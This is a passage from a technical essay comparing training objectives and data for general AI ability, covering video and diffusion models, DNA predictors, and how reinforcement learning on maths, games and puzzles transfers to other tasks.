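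Video models do seem to do some real problem-solving during generation. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) finds that this happens mainly over the steps of noise removal, rather than over successive frames, which Wiedemer and colleagues had compared to the written steps of a language model's reasoning. When a model solves a maze, the early steps contain several possible paths at once, and later steps discard the worse ones until one remains.

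More training on such tasks helps up to a point. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), researchers trained Wan2.2, a public video model, on up to a million clips from 100 computer-generated tasks. As the number of clips grew, the model improved on both familiar and new kinds of task. Both scores then levelled off well below human performance, and the score on new tasks remained the lower of the two.

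Generators have done better at perception than at reasoning. Gabeur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro by mixing a small share of vision tasks into its usual training data. The resulting model, Vision Banana, outputs its answers as coloured images. If asked to mark a skateboard in pure yellow, it produces an image from which a program can extract the yellow pixels.

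On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, Vision Banana's labels overlapped the correct ones by 69.9%, compared with 65.2% for the specialist SAM 3. Neither had trained on Cityscapes, and a system that had trained on it reached 84.2%. Vision Banana also slightly beat a leading specialist at estimating distances, and it remained about as good as Nano Banana Pro at making and editing pictures. Most of its perceptual ability probably came from learning to generate images, since the added data was a small share of the mixture. But the researchers did not fine-tune another network in the same way for comparison, and a generator that follows written instructions has already learned a lot about how words relate to pictures.

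### Text, video and the record of thought

Language models have become much more general than video models, even though video contains far more information about the physical world and predicting the next frame resembles predicting the next word. In a 2025 essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine suggested that this is because text, unlike video, records the results of human thinking. A model that learns to predict text can therefore copy some of that thinking without having to work out from experience how the world behaves.

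Suppose a video shows a chess player considering a move for ten minutes. A model can predict nearly every frame without knowing any chess, because hardly anything moves. Knowing the rules would help it predict the moment when a piece moves, but that moment accounts for very few of the pixels. A model does need some grasp of chess to predict an annotated record of the game well, because the record gives the player's move, the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

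Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, who helped develop JEPA, take a different view. They argue that the physical world is too rich and random for predicting every pixel to be a useful objective. They think a system should learn a compact description of the world and predict how that description changes, which would let it simulate the effects of its actions and adapt quickly to new tasks. On this view, video models have fallen short largely because they predict pixels.

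Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that when models predict one token at a time, their errors grow exponentially with the length of the output. If every step had a 1% chance of a fatal error, only 37% of outputs would reach 100 steps without one. But the argument assumes that models cannot correct their mistakes. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions also get worse over longer sequences, so the problem is not limited to language models.

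JEPA's results support part of LeCun's case. V-JEPA 2 is good at recognising motion and can serve as the basis for a robot planner after little robot training. But Vision Banana is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of his claim, because it gained broad perceptual skills from a network that had learned to produce pixels. JEPA has also not yet shown the breadth of a language model. Each of V-JEPA 2's abilities needed its own classifier or predictor, and it answered questions about videos only after Assran and colleagues connected it to a language model.

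Levine's explanation fits the pattern of successes and failures better. Networks trained on images and video do well at perception, which depends on what is visible, and poorly at abstract rules, which people more often write down. Web-DINO's improvement after training on charts and documents also fits, since those images record human thought. But the explanation overstates the difference between text and video, because videos of people also contain traces of their intentions. V-JEPA 2 uses such traces when it predicts a cook's next action. None of these experiments trained a text model and a video model with the same computing power and then gave both the same tests, so the pattern could also reflect the greater effort developers have put into language models.

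If text records much of human reasoning, some of that reasoning should carry over to images. Han and colleagues tested this in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) by training language models on different mixtures of text and then connecting them to a vision network. They found that visual reasoning skill came mainly from reasoning-heavy text, such as code, mathematics and academic writing. Perception benefited from a broad range of text and depended more on the vision network and on later training with images.

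How a problem is presented can matter as much as the reasoning it requires. In Wiedemer and colleagues' maze tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes drawn with typed characters, but fell behind on 9×9 mazes and struggled when given the maze as an image.

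## Is the breadth due to the objective or to the data?

GPT-3 and AlphaZero differ in both objective and data, so researchers need other comparisons to separate the effects of each. They can train models on the same text with different objectives, or keep next-token prediction and replace the text with other data, such as DNA. If the breadth comes mainly from the text, models trained on that text with other objectives should be broad too. If the breadth comes mainly from next-token prediction, a model that predicts DNA should show some of it.

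### Next words and missing words

In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained models on 168 billion tokens of web text. They trained some to predict the next token and others to fill in passages with 15% of the tokens hidden, in runs of about three.

The cleanest comparison uses the same design for both models, a causal decoder, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones. Halfway through training, models with 4.8 billion weights were tested on about 30 tasks without being shown examples. The next-token model averaged 42.4% and the masked model 37.8%, while guessing would give 32.9%. But the test favours next-token prediction, because it involves continuing a prompt and the masked model was trained only to fill gaps.

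Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the fully trained models on a large collection of tasks written as instructions, and tested them on 11 datasets outside that collection. Guessing would score 41.7%.

| Design | Next-token objective | Masked objective |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | 51.4% | 50.3% |
| Non-causal decoder (reads the prompt in both directions) | 54.0% | 55.2% |
| Encoder-decoder (separate parts for reading and writing) | 45.8% | 60.6% |

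The best model was trained to fill in gaps, even though its loss covered only about 18% of the tokens it processed. The encoder-decoders have 11 billion weights but took about as much computing power to train as the others. Which objective transfers better therefore depends on the architecture and on the training that follows.

Models also seem to learn much of the same thing from the two objectives. A model switched from masked prediction to next-token prediction needed 105 billion more tokens to reach the loss that a model trained from scratch reached after 168 billion. Switching in the other direction saved even more. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) likewise found that next-token prediction followed by masked prediction worked better than masked prediction alone.

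Masked models can also learn from examples in their input. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, tested DeBERTa, a masked model from 2020 with 1.5 billion weights. To generate text without further training, Samuel put mask tokens after the prompt, had the model fill in the first one, and repeated this for each new token. The scores below are for prompts with one example, and GPT-3 is the version with 1.3 billion weights.

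| Tasks | DeBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 68.4 | 57.8 |
| Completing stories and resolving pronouns | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| Factual and common-sense questions | 33.3 | 36.3 |

Without an example, DeBERTa's translation score was only 1.3, so the example helped a lot. The model was weak at recalling facts, answering 14.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 26.5% for GPT-3. Samuel suggests that training puts less pressure on a masked model to store facts in its weights, because it can often find a missing fact elsewhere in the passage.

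These scores show that in-context learning doesn't require next-token prediction. We can't use them to rank the objectives, because DeBERTa trained with over three times as much computation as this GPT-3, but on a much smaller and cleaner collection of mostly English text, which probably hurt its translation.

### Language models that learn by diffusion

BERT and DeBERTa hide a fixed share of the tokens, usually 15%, so they never practise writing a passage from nothing. Masked diffusion models vary the share. For each passage, the training program picks a number t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and calculates:

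loss = −(1/t) × Σ log p(hidden token | visible tokens), summed over the hidden tokens

If t is 0.2, about 200 tokens in a passage of 1,000 are hidden, and the loss on each is multiplied by 5. If t is 0.9, about 900 are hidden, and the loss on each is multiplied by about 1.1. The average of this loss is an upper limit on the model's true loss for the whole passage. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several steps, usually beginning with the tokens it predicts most confidently.

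Nie, Zhu and colleagues used this method to train LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025). They also trained smaller diffusion and next-token models on the same data. The two models with one billion weights had identical architectures and settings, while the larger pairs differed slightly in size. For the same amount of computation, the diffusion models did about as well overall as the next-token models across six tasks. They did better on school mathematics and worse on questions about everyday physics.

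The full LLaDA scored 65.9% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and Meta's next-token model LLaMA 3 8B scored 65.4%. This comparison is weaker evidence about the objective because the models were trained on different data, 2.3 trillion tokens for LLaDA and 15 trillion for LLaMA 3.

One difference does follow naturally from the objectives. Nie and colleagues gave models lines from famous Chinese poems and asked for the next or previous line. GPT-4o correctly gave 82.7% of next lines and 34.3% of previous lines, compared with 48.8% and 42.4% for LLaDA. A next-token model is trained only to predict later words from earlier ones, while LLaDA is trained equally often in both directions.

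Diffusion models have since improved. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor trained on 12 trillion tokens. The successor averaged 63.9% on eight benchmarks, against 63.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model. After fine-tuning, the successor scored 67.1% and Qwen2.5 scored 77.1% on a slightly different set of tests. Qwen2.5 had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is not fully matched. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled diffusion language models to 100 billion weights.

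Diffusion learns less efficiently than next-token prediction when text is plentiful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to measure the gap. Diffusion needed 17.8 times as much compute to reach the same loss when its loss was measured by an upper bound. That bound averages over random orders of filling in the tokens, which the models do not use when they write. When the loss was measured with the order they do use, the figure fell to 12.8.

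Most recent diffusion models write in blocks from left to right, and fill in the tokens in any order within each block. With this method and a more efficient architecture, the multiple fell further:

| Tokens per block | Computing power relative to next-token prediction |
|---|---|
| 32 | 7.8 times |
| 16 | 6.3 times |
| 8 | 4.6 times |
| 4 | 3.0 times |

With one token per block, a model would be predicting the next token, so diffusion needs less training the more it resembles next-token prediction. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that some left-to-right order helps a model learn language. The ranking on eight benchmarks broadly followed the ranking by loss. These models had at most 2.1 billion weights, so the multiples may differ for larger ones. But so far, the choice between the two objectives has affected how much training a model needs to gain broad ability much more than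 whether it gains it.

### Getting more out of the same text

The advantage reverses when text is scarce and models are trained on it many times. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind on small samples of web text. With 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes through the sample. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, and its true loss may be lower because that figure is an upper bound. With 500 million tokens, the diffusion model scored higher on seven of nine benchmarks, including one of science questions, where it scored 79.1% against 67.8%.

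A next-token model gets the same prediction problems on every pass through a text, while a diffusion model gets new ones because different words are missing each time. To test this explanation, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained next-token models on the same text in several shuffled orders. Using more orders lowered the loss, and with 16 the models nearly matched diffusion. As with the levels in CoinRun, more varied problems made it harder for the model to rely on memorization.

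Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same reversal with larger models. After 480 passes over one billion tokens, a diffusion model scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, compared with 41% for a next-token model. They estimate that diffusion needs over a hundred times as much computing power as next-token prediction to reach its full potential on repeated data. When they supplied plenty of unique text, next-token prediction kept its lead.

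Researchers disagree about why diffusion models have an advantage. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes it mainly to the random removal of tokens. It reports that next-token models do as well or better with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Ni and colleagues had found that hiding some of the input or using dropout helped next-token models but still left them well behind diffusion models. The studies may differ in how carefully they tuned these settings. Either way, how a developer presents a text affects how much a model learns from it.

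### DNA, automata and chess

Next-token prediction can be applied to any sequence, including a genome, which is a long sequence of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Evo2 is a family of models with up to 40 billion weights, trained mainly to predict the next letter. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether Evo2 could learn rules unrelated to biology.

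The experiment used 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. The prompts for Evo2 used two randomly chosen letters in place of 0 and 1, and those for the language model Qwen3 used two random digits. Each prompt gave several pairs that followed a rule, then a new string to transform. If the first pair is AAACACCC and CCCACAAA, the rule could be "reverse the string" or "swap A and C", so the model needs another pair to tell which it is.

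Both families improved steadily, gaining roughly the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. With one example, Evo2 did far worse than a program that always guesses the most common output. Evo2 was best at copying and at changes to neighbouring letters, while Qwen3 was better at rules that depend on a single bit or on the whole string, such as which bit is more common. Evo2 also learned from examples to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on.

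Breslow and colleagues conclude that in-context learning comes from large-scale prediction of any data rich in patterns, rather than from something specific to human language. Genomes are full of repeats, so this fits the earlier finding that networks learn to use their context when items recur in bursts. Like language models, Evo2 learned a way of finding patterns, but it has no knowledge of French or law, and nobody could ask it a question in words.

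Artificial sequences can also prepare a model for language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to the states of their neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, a small network supplies the rule. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a model that first predicted tokens from such grids and then trained on ordinary text. Training on the grids first produced modest but statistically significant gains on reasoning tests, including school mathematics problems. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which carry information between positions in a sequence. The grids contain no facts about the world, so the model had probably learned something about how to use its context, though it still needed text before it could answer questions.

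Researchers could make a more direct comparison with AlphaZero, which learned chess from reward, by training a network to predict the next token in lists of chess moves. The network would probably have to keep track of the pieces to predict the moves well, and it might become better at following other sequences. But lists of moves contain no grammar or history, so the network couldn't learn these from them under any objective. None of the studies compared here ran this experiment.

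### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can predict its data well without learning the general law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict them accurately. They then tested what it had learned with an "inductive bias probe", which gives a model a small amount of data from a new task and examines how it extrapolates.

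Newton's law gives the force between two bodies:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should readily extrapolate to the correct forces. This model did not, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose a planet moves in a circle at constant speed and a program records its position, measured from the centre, at regular intervals. Then:

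next position = c × current position − previous position

The number c depends only on the angle that the planet covers between observations, so the program can calculate it from three earlier positions. The formula then predicts every later position exactly, without using mass, force or gravity. It can't predict what would happen if the star's mass doubled, or how a dropped stone falls. The trained model may not have used this formula, but its objective had the same gap, because it rewarded correct positions and not correct forces.

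This result counts against the idea that next-token prediction leads to general understanding whatever the data. A predictor might still learn gravity from more varied data that included cases simpler rules get wrong. Vafa and colleagues also found that models with better results on the probes did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that rely on the same underlying laws, so whether a model learns the laws or simpler rules matters for transfer as well as for explanation.

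### Which combinations have produced broad transfer?

The table shows these results alongside those for games. "Reward" means training from random weights, and "not tested" means no study compared here tested that combination for transfer.

| Data | Next-token prediction | Masked prediction or diffusion | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied web text | Broad (GPT-3) | Broad (LLaDA) | Not tested |
| DNA | Limited: picks up abstract rules from examples | Not tested | Not tested |
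| Cellular automata | Limited: helps with learning language later | Not tested | Not tested |
| Planetary orbits | Poor: did not extend to forces | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chess | Not tested | Not tested | Narrow (AlphaZero) |
| Many games or generated tasks | Limited: learns new Atari games faster | Not tested | Limited: handles new tasks in the same world (XLand) |

Only training on varied text has produced broad transfer, and it has done so with more than one objective. The data therefore seem to explain more of the breadth than the choice of which words to predict does. But all of these objectives were forms of prediction, so the results can't show that every objective would work.

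The most informative case missing from the table is training on text with a reward objective, and it would be hard to test. An untrained network that picks at random from 50,000 tokens has about a 3 in 10²⁴ chance of producing a particular five-token answer, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from. A network trained to predict text, by contrast, gets a useful correction from nearly every token.

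Masked prediction on DNA would be easier to test. Breslow and colleagues note that most earlier genomic models are encoders, which don't write sequences one letter at a time. Samuel's method of adding masks after a prompt might let researchers give these encoders the same bit-string puzzles that Evo2 was given.

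## What does reinforcement learning add to a language model?

Training a model only to predict text does not teach it to favor right answers over wrong ones. If a third of the web pages about a puzzle give a wrong answer, the best predictor assigns wrong answers a third of the probability. Developers therefore usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers.

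Reward produced only narrow skill in AlphaZero, and even the XLand agent, which trained on a huge range of generated tasks, learned skills limited to one simulated world. But those networks started with random weights, while a language model already has broad abilities when RL begins, so the same kind of objective could affect it differently.

### Learning from marked answers

In RL with checkable rewards, a program marks the model's answers. For maths it compares the final result with the known one, and for code it runs tests. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

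1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the group's average.
4. Training makes the tokens in the better answers more probable and those in the worse answers less probable.

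The size of the change depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A right answer counts for more when right answers are rare. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them.

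GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gains probability along with the good steps. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, explain how the method can still teach good reasoning. They define the credit that each step deserves as:

credit = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

Pang and Wang prove that, with large groups, GRPO's average update on a problem is approximately proportional to one that credits each step by how much it raises the model's chance of solving the problem. A step that raises the chance from 20% to 50% gets a credit of 0.3, and a detour that leaves it at 20% gets none. Detours appear in both right and wrong answers, so their effects tend to cancel out. A developer can therefore train a model to reason without showing it any worked solutions.

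### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss offers a rough natural experiment, because some of its models have nearly the same loss but had different training afterwards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to the record on behalf of Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. The response points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, and compares the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures from it:

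| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Close to the other two Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Close to the other two Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Close to the other two Claude models | 140 |

Unlike GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. The losses of Claude and GPT models are not comparable, because Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data.

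A 22-point gap is very large. By Epoch AI's formula, a model at 127 should score about 2% on ARC-AGI and a model at 149 about 68%. This assumes that the two companies' scales match, and they seem to match well. Epoch AI itself puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval for o3 of 145.3 to 148.5.

Lower loss helped too. GPT-4.5 scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss is about 0.03 lower, which is more than a year's progress at the rate OpenAI's models improved before 2026. But o3 gained more than twice as much with almost no change in loss. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to put a lower limit on its capabilities, but no upper limit.

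Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

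RL may not account for all of these gains. OpenAI keeps the details of its training secret, but the best guess in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that the company combined RL on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality data. Reasoning models also use more computing power for each answer, which can raise a score without any further training. In *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), one of OpenAI's later models, GPT-5.6 Sol, earned 11.4% of the maximum reward on the survival game Craftax at high reasoning effort and 15.8% at maximum effort, with the same weights. But a model has to learn to use extra computation well, and that is part of what RL trains.

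A higher index score also doesn't prove that skills have transferred. Many benchmarks consist of maths, science or programming problems with checkable answers, and developers can train on similar problems directly.

### How fast do models improve at a fixed loss?

Ivanov estimated how much models improve for reasons other than loss, using the 19 open-weight reasoning models described earlier. The analysis fits this formula:

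predicted index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The estimate of c is 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is how much higher a model scores than one with the same loss released a year earlier. Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast as progress overall (interval 35% to 75%).

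Limiting the analysis to one laboratory's models could noticeably change the estimate, but 52% stayed within the margin of error in every variation Ivanov tried.

The release date stands in for everything besides loss that changed over those 18 months, including better RL but also better fine-tuning, longer reasoning, and training data that more closely resembles the benchmarks. All 19 were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the jump from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, which was 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly if their developers could no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort into later stages.

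These figures show that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Researchers need to train the same base model in different ways to find out whether RL causes the difference and whether its effects extend beyond the training problems.

### RL compared with imitating worked solutions

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained three versions of the base model Qwen3-14B on the same maths problems. One learned by GRPO, with only the correct answers as a guide. The other two learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that reached the correct answer. One of these two imitated solutions written in the larger model's "thinking" mode, which writes out long reasoning, and the other imitated solutions written without it.

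| Test | Base model | RL | Fine-tuning, long reasoning | Fine-tuning, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
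| Non-reasoning tasks (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

RL on maths improved the model at everything in the table. Training it to imitate long reasoning instead made it nearly as good at maths but worse at programming. It also scored less than half as much as the base model on non-reasoning tasks, such as answering questions about a short passage and following instructions.

Part of RL's gain on the non-reasoning tasks may come from better-formatted answers. The base model scored only 10.0 on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, while GPT-2 scored 55 in 2019. The two studies may have scored the test differently, but the base model is far more capable than GPT-2 and can surely read a short passage, so it probably failed to answer in the expected form. RL raised its score to 28.2. On the other three tests the average rose only from 57.5 to 61.6, and the score for following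 instructions hardly changed. Format may also explain some of the damage from fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model's score for recognising false statements fell from 35.7 to 2.3, which is hard to explain by lost knowledge alone.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 public reasoning models and found that those trained with RL consistently transferred better. They measured this with an index:

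transfer = average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain on maths × 100

Relative gains can mislead when the starting score is low. The version that imitated solutions without long reasoning has a transfer score of 741.5 for other kinds of reasoning, although it got worse at programming and medical questions. Its planning score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, and that increase outweighs all the other changes. The separate scores in the table are a better guide than the transfer score.

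RL may do less damage than fine-tuning because it makes some of the model's own answers more likely and others less likely, while fine-tuning pulls the model towards another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues compared each trained model's token probabilities with the base model's and found that RL had changed them much less. On maths problems, RL mainly affected logical words such as "but" and "so", whereas fine-tuning also changed many words unrelated to the task.

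A second measure, the change in the networks' internal activations, fits this explanation less well. On non-reasoning tasks, the average change was almost the same for RL (36.9) and fine-tuning on long reasoning (38.2), yet the RL model improved on these tasks and the fine-tuned model got much worse. The experiment also changes both the objective and who wrote the solutions. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions would separate their effects.

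Still, the result complicates the contrast between broad prediction and narrow reward. Supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on a small, specialised set of texts, made a general model narrower here. Reinforcement learning on the same problems preserved the model's breadth and probably added to it.

### Games and puzzles as training material

If RL on maths can improve a model's programming, RL on games might too. GlyphBench contains more than 360 games and puzzles, each presented as a grid of text characters with a key. The model reads the grid, names an action such as "move left", and sees the new grid. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 100 of the games together. Its average return on new rounds of these games rose from 0.012 to 0.319, on a scale from −1 to 1.

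They then gave it three attempts at each of 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles. The problems came from 31 tasks in categories such as algebra, geometry and graphs. For comparison, they used the same method to train other copies of the model on 100 maths problems or 100 programming problems.

| Training | Correct answers on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.0% |
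| Programming | 59.0% |
| Maths | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

The model trained on games had never practised these puzzles, which call for a direct answer instead of a series of moves. It did best on algebra, graphs, games and ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles, while the maths-trained model did best on geometry and cognition. Results on maths competitions and on SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, were inconclusive.

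The 7.4-point improvement over the original model is good evidence of transfer, but the 1.2-point lead over maths is a weak basis for preferring games. The lead's 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0 reflects the choice of puzzles and attempts, not variation between training runs. The games also offered more variety, since each can start from many different positions. Training used 3,200 groups of attempts, so the maths model would have trained on each of its 100 problems about 32 times. A larger set of maths problems might have closed the gap, as more levels did in CoinRun.

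Results also depend on the training settings. In the game Snake, raising the step size from 0.000001 to 0.000005 improved the final return on the easy level from 0.59 to 0.90, but at 0.00001 performance collapsed towards zero. A single method applied to games, maths and programming may therefore work better for one than for the others.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite two other studies that found transfer from games. ViGaL used arcade games to train models that can process images, which improved their scores on MathVista and MMMU, two tests of reasoning about images. In the second study, RL on Sokoban or Tetris improved performance on other games, planning problems and an online shopping task.

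Bush and colleagues examined a Sokoban agent that was trained from random weights and had learned to plan, but its plans described where boxes would go. A language model that practises Sokoban already has ways of reasoning about many subjects, and reward can strengthen those that would help elsewhere, such as checking a plan before acting on it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because no study here trained both kinds of network on the same games and then gave them the same tests.

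### When a learned method doesn't carry over

Pang and Wang show that transfer can fail even between versions of one task. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that changes one string of digits into another, along with one of the function's outputs, and asked for two different inputs that produce that output.

Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 13. The input's first digit must be 1 or 6 and its second 3 or 8, so 18 and 63 are both correct. Pang and Wang call this reasoning derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole strings and check them one at a time. Enumeration gets much harder as the strings get longer. With this function, one in 625 four-digit strings would be correct, but only about one in 10 million ten-digit strings.

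The researchers trained the model with RL on 18 functions and tested it on others. With outputs of four to six digits, as in training, it used derivation 85% of the time and got about 90% right. They then made the task harder in four ways:

- asking for three to six inputs instead of two
- giving outputs of six to ten digits
- making both of these changes together
- using functions whose input and output have different lengths

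Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model only had to find more inputs, but fell to 6% when the lengths differed. The model had learned to use derivation, but it did so less than half the time on the three harder versions, where the method was most needed. In most failures, it enumerated strings until it ran out of space.

Adding a second kind of task largely solved the problem. In half of the new training problems, each output had only one possible input. These problems were no harder overall, and they resembled the final tests less because they required only one solution. Accuracy on the original task hardly changed, but the model used derivation almost twice as often on the harder versions and did much better on them. Pang and Wang's further experiments indicate that neither greater variety nor greater difficulty was the main reason.

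They argue instead that when only one answer is right, guessing rarely succeeds, so reward favours derivation more strongly. Cutting the maximum answer length from 8,000 to 5,000 tokens and restricting which digits the solution could contain also made guessing less useful, and both changes led to more derivation. But the model must also be able to carry out the method it uses. Training on three single-answer problems for every ordinary one produced the most derivation but lower accuracy than an equal mixture, partly because the model got less practice at finding several solutions.

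The two models also seem to choose their methods differently. The researchers could predict the first model's method from its activations better than chance before it had written any analysis of the function, but they could predict the second model's only after it had examined the function. This suggests that the first model chose its method out of habit, while the second adapted its method to the problem.

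On six sets of maths problems that neither RL model had trained on, the original model averaged 35.1%, the first RL model 35.9% and the second 39.8%. The second RL model's lead depends on a small number of problems. Two of the sets come from AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, so the model's rise from 3.3% to 10% on the 2025 set is only two more correct answers.

This failure resembles that of the CoinRun agents, which could get reward without looking for the coin. Enumeration worked often enough on short strings that training did not eliminate it. A pretrained model starts with more methods than a network with random weights, but the training problems still determine which methods reinforcement learning reinforces.

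### Does RL create new abilities?

RL may give a model abilities that it did not have before, or it may only make the model use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, the chance of success within k independent attempts is:

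chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models matched or overtook them when both had many. On this evidence, RL mostly made the models more likely to use reasoning that the base models could already produce, and made some other correct solutions less likely.

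Pang and Wang list studies on both sides. One of the replies, *ProRL* (2025), argues that RL extends what a model can solve if training lasts long enough. In another, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used artificial string functions and found that RL can teach a model to combine skills in a way that carries over to new tasks. Pang and Wang regard their own work as compatible with either side. They chose their model because the task was at the edge of its abilities. RL brought the model to about 90%, but its later failures came from choosing the wrong one of two methods.

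Success within many attempts is an imperfect test of whether a model already has an ability. The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A base model may also reach the right number by faulty reasoning. But a model can also score low despite having the ability. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol earned 0.3% of the maximum reward in Craftax when given the game's original text descriptions and 11.4% when given the same game as a grid. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so much of the difficulty came from how the game was presented.

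GRPO depends on abilities the model already has to some degree. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 3% of groups of 32 answers will contain a correct one, and the model learns nothing from the others. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, it will in practice never receive a reward. RL can still help the model solve such problems indirectly. Practice on easier problems may raise its chance of success on harder ones until some attempts succeed and it can learn from them.

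For long tasks, the distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one becomes less useful. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 90% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, and RL raises that rate to 99%. Its chance of completing a 20-step solution rises from 12% to 82%, but the base model would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in a few dozen attempts. With 200 steps, the chance rises from less than one in a billion to 13%. The base model could already do every step, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the whole solution.

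## What makes an objective favour general ability?

Varied text has produced broad models, while chess and DNA have not. But text differs from chess in several ways at once, and researchers have proposed at least four explanations of what matters:

- Training covers so many tasks that one shared mechanism works better than a separate trick for each.
- The network is too small to memorise an answer for every case, so it has to learn general rules.
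- The objective rewards distant goals, which an agent can reach only if it knows how its world works.
- The data already record human reasoning, and the model learns to reproduce it.

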